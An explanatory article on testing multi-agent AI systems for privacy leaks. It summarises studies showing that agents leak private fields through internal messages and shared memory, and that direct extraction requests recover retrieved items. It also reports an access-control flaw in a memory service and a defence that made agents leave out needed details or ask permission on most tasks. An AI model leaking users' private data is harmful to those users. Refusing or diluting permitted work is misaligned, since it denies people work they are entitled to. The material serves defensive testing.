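El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much a check of answers alone would miss. They ran 1,000 scenarios on each of five models, with one agent coordinating and another doing part of the work. A typical scenario held 29 private fields, of which the task needed three. Any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. These are the results for 4,979 traces, or records of runs:

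| Channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |

The paper's figure of 57.8% for internal channels is the average of the last two rows. In 41.7% of all traces, an internal channel leaked but the answer did not. Only 68.9% of traces leaked anywhere, so checking answers alone would have missed about 60% of the traces with a leak. The paper understates the problem by describing the 41.7% as a share of violations rather than of all traces.

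Such a check would also have favoured the wrong design. The pair leaked in 27.2% of its answers, compared with 43.2% for a single agent, but it leaked far more often overall when internal leaks were counted. In a smaller test, filtering the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

These figures count unnecessary sharing between agents, and an unauthorised person may never see the shared information. The models all date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of its messages between agents and Mistral Large in 96.2%. The half of the scenarios without an attack gave almost the same results, so attacks don't explain the high rates. But in a separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, only 28% to 35% of messages between agents contained leaks, so the rate depends heavily on the set-up.

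The gap persists in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma. In one, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick, and the assistant's searches return fertility appointments and emails about IVF. Across the models, 24% to 40% of final messages leaked something, while 82% to 94% of scenarios had a violation at some stage. Many of those violations occurred because Emma overshared or a calendar returned too much, and they may have done her no harm. They matter more when the agent has a memory and can save what it retrieved.

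The wording of the questions matters as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared the private items a system selected internally with those an outsider could recover by asking for them. They sent 30 extraction requests in each of five runs, using models from several providers:

| Source of the private items | Requests that recovered something | Requests that recovered everything selected |
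|---|---|---|
| Two agents with memory | 100% | 100% |
| A document search | 80% to 98% | 0% to 21% |
| A workflow with tools | 27% to 100% | 26% to 100% |

When the tool workflow was given similar tasks that didn't ask it to reveal anything, no model leaked in more than 6.7% of trials. A tester who asks only ordinary questions could conclude that a leaky system is safe. Testers should sometimes ask the agent outright to list the notes it used, as a curious colleague might. The systems in these trials were small and controlled (the document search covered five documents), so the percentages don't predict how often agents would leak in a real office.

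### An audit of a live memory service

The best example of testing a running product is the audit that Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) ran on their own service, MemClaw, on 30 May and reported in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They set up four groups of six agents. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one to share with its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then looked for all eight secrets, which made 192 probes. The rules allowed 28 of these and forbade 164.

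Searching by meaning returned the secret in 72 of the 164 cases where access was forbidden (43.9%) and failed to find it in 4 of the 28 cases where access was permitted. Fetching the secret by its identifier returned it in all 164 forbidden cases.

The second result broke no rule, because the researchers had used a key that gave access to every item in the customer account. They therefore repeated the fetch with a key that belonged to one low-trust agent. MemClaw still returned another group's memory, which the rules forbade. It had identified the agent correctly, but the function that fetched memories checked only that the memory belonged to the same customer.

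The developers fixed that function the next day. In a new test, which covered only fetching by identifier, it refused all 36 attempts by low-trust agents to read across groups and allowed all 36 by trusted agents. The original searches had also used the account-wide key, with the agent's group supplied as a filter. The 43.9% therefore shows that the filter was unreliable, but not how often an agent with its own key would have got through.

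An employer can avoid the same ambiguity by testing with each person's own account, never an administrator's. It should also test every route to the data. In another MemClaw experiment, 80 searches by agents from outside the group found nothing, so a company that ran only that test would have thought the search was sound.

A test can also pass falsely because it runs too early. Margalit and colleagues first read the service's immediate reply to check whether new facts had replaced contradictory old ones, and found no replacements in 200 cases. When they waited and checked again, they found 98. A leak test run before the agent has saved anything will pass for the same reason.

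### How many probes are enough

If a tester runs 300 independent probes and the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of finding no leaks is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so after 300 clean probes, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when none of them finds a leak.

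At a company that sends its agent 20,000 requests a day, 1% of them might touch restricted facts. That makes 200 requests, and a 1% leak rate would mean two leaks a day, or about 500 in a working year. More probes lower the ceiling:

| Clean probes | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
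| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

To rule out more than one leak in a month of 20 working days, this company would need about 12,000 probes without a leak, which is too many to run by hand. It usually takes less work to inspect the assembled context, where a broken access filter should show up within a few probes, and to save the large automated runs for testing whether the model withholds restricted facts that are in its context. The company should also count how many real requests touch restricted facts, since the 1% used here is a guess. The upper limit on leaks holds only for requests that resemble the probes.

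### Related probes and repeated runs

Three hundred probes are rarely independent. If the tester asks about 30 markers in ten ways each, an agent that never saved a particular marker will pass all ten probes for it. A standard correction divides the number of probes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of probes per marker and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 300 probes count as about 55 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1% to 5.3%, or 11 leaks a day. With *ρ* at 1, they count as only 30.

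A test that finds no leaks can't be used to estimate *ρ*, the correlation between answers to questions about the same marker. A cautious tester should therefore use the number of markers as the sample size, rather than the number of questions, and add markers before adding phrasings. The MemClaw audit's 192 probes covered only eight secrets. Its published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the probes were independent.

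Failures on different tasks can be much more independent. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six office and personal tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided a leak in 89.5% of tasks. It completed 52.9% of sequences without a leak, close to the 51% expected over six tasks if its failures were independent. If a morning's work is six tasks like these, an agent that looks fairly safe on a single request can therefore leak something about every other morning.

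Repeating an identical probe measures how much the model's behavior varies by chance. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one model leaked through its tool requests in 31% of trials on average, but the standard deviation across five runs was 35 percentage points, so a single run could easily have looked safe. Testers should report each run separately and record the model version, but they should not count five repeats of one question as tests of five different facts.

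### When the grader is wrong

A person or program also has to judge whether each answer contains a leak. Searching for the marker's exact words is easy and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses paraphrases. In AgentLeak's test of its own detectors, searching for unique codes caught only 8% of leaks. If a detector that weak found no matches in 300 probes, the leak rate could still be about 12%. Huang and colleagues' exact matching missed only 12 of 100 leaking outputs, so a tester can't assume a standard error rate.

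A language model can recognise paraphrases, but it also flags innocent answers. Its errors can be corrected for:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

AgentLeak's judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 7.4%. If it flagged 5% of an agent's answers, the corrected leak rate would be only 0.2%, because nearly all the flags would be mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these error rates on answers that people have also graded, and including the uncertainty from that sample in the final margin of error.

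The correction fails when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology case in which the judge was almost useless on one model's answers, and several corrected comparisons ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. An employer that compares its agent before and after an update should therefore check the judge's accuracy on answers from both versions.

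For a small office test, it is simpler to have a person read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. When Staab and colleagues re-examined 91 failures flagged on an older benchmark, only 47 were real mistakes by the agent. The others came from faults in the test or the grading, or were too ambiguous to call.

### Testing for too much caution

Each forbidden probe needs a matching permitted probe, or an agent could pass by refusing everything. If the guest must not learn the price the team would accept from Harwell Tiles, the teammate who is preparing the offer must still be able to get it. A small number of permitted probes gives only a rough estimate of how often the agent misses. MemClaw's search missed 4 of 28, which is consistent with a true miss rate from 6% to 32%.

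Testers should score what an agent's answer contains, as CI-Work does with its conveyance measure, because counting refusals can miss tasks the agent did badly. Staab and colleagues built a defence that plans each task and works out what every recipient could infer before acting. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the defence fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57. It also caused 240 failures on tasks the model had completed without it, and 201 of these involved no leak with or without the defence. The agent took no action in only 23 of those 201 cases. In the other 178, it acted but left out necessary details, used the wrong recipient or finished only part of the job.

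Constant requests for permission are another form of overcaution. With the same defence, GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user on 89.4% of tasks. Counting approved consultations as passes raised its share of successful sequences from 69.9% to 98.2%. Even at a much lower rate of requests, real employees would probably start clicking "approve" without reading, so a test should report how often the agent asks.

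### When to test again

Any change to the model, the memory rules or the search can invalidate earlier test results. El Yagoubi and colleagues expect periodic retesting to be necessary because agent frameworks keep changing, and Anthropic's rules for Claude Tag changed within months of launch. An employer can also invalidate results by connecting a new mailbox, fine-tuning the model or opening a private channel to the whole company.

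Between planned tests, these signs should prompt a new one:

| Sign | What to test |
|---|---|
| A marker appears in a log or answer outside its audience | Every route to that marker, immediately |
| New notes have no owner, source or audience | What the agent saves, and who can retrieve it |
| The logs show retrieved items from a channel the person asking can't open | Access, using that person's own account |
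| "Not found" replies, refusals or permission requests suddenly increase | Permitted probes |
| A deleted fact comes back | Deletion, including indirect questions |
| Someone asks "How did it know that?" | The stored items and context behind that answer |
| Someone receives a colleague's preferences or definitions | Whether notes carry the right owner |

Leaving a few markers in place permanently makes the first sign possible. User complaints are a less reliable warning. In Staab and colleagues' tests, 86% to 92% of the leaks by undefended agents happened on tasks the agent completed successfully, so the person asking had no reason to complain. A short monthly test would catch some of the leaks nobody reports.

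When a probe finds a leak, the tester should save the exact request, the stored item and the context before anyone changes the system. After the repair, the tester should repeat that probe and add new ones with different markers. MemClaw's 36 correct refusals after its fix were encouraging, but Margalit and colleagues calculated that the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.6%.
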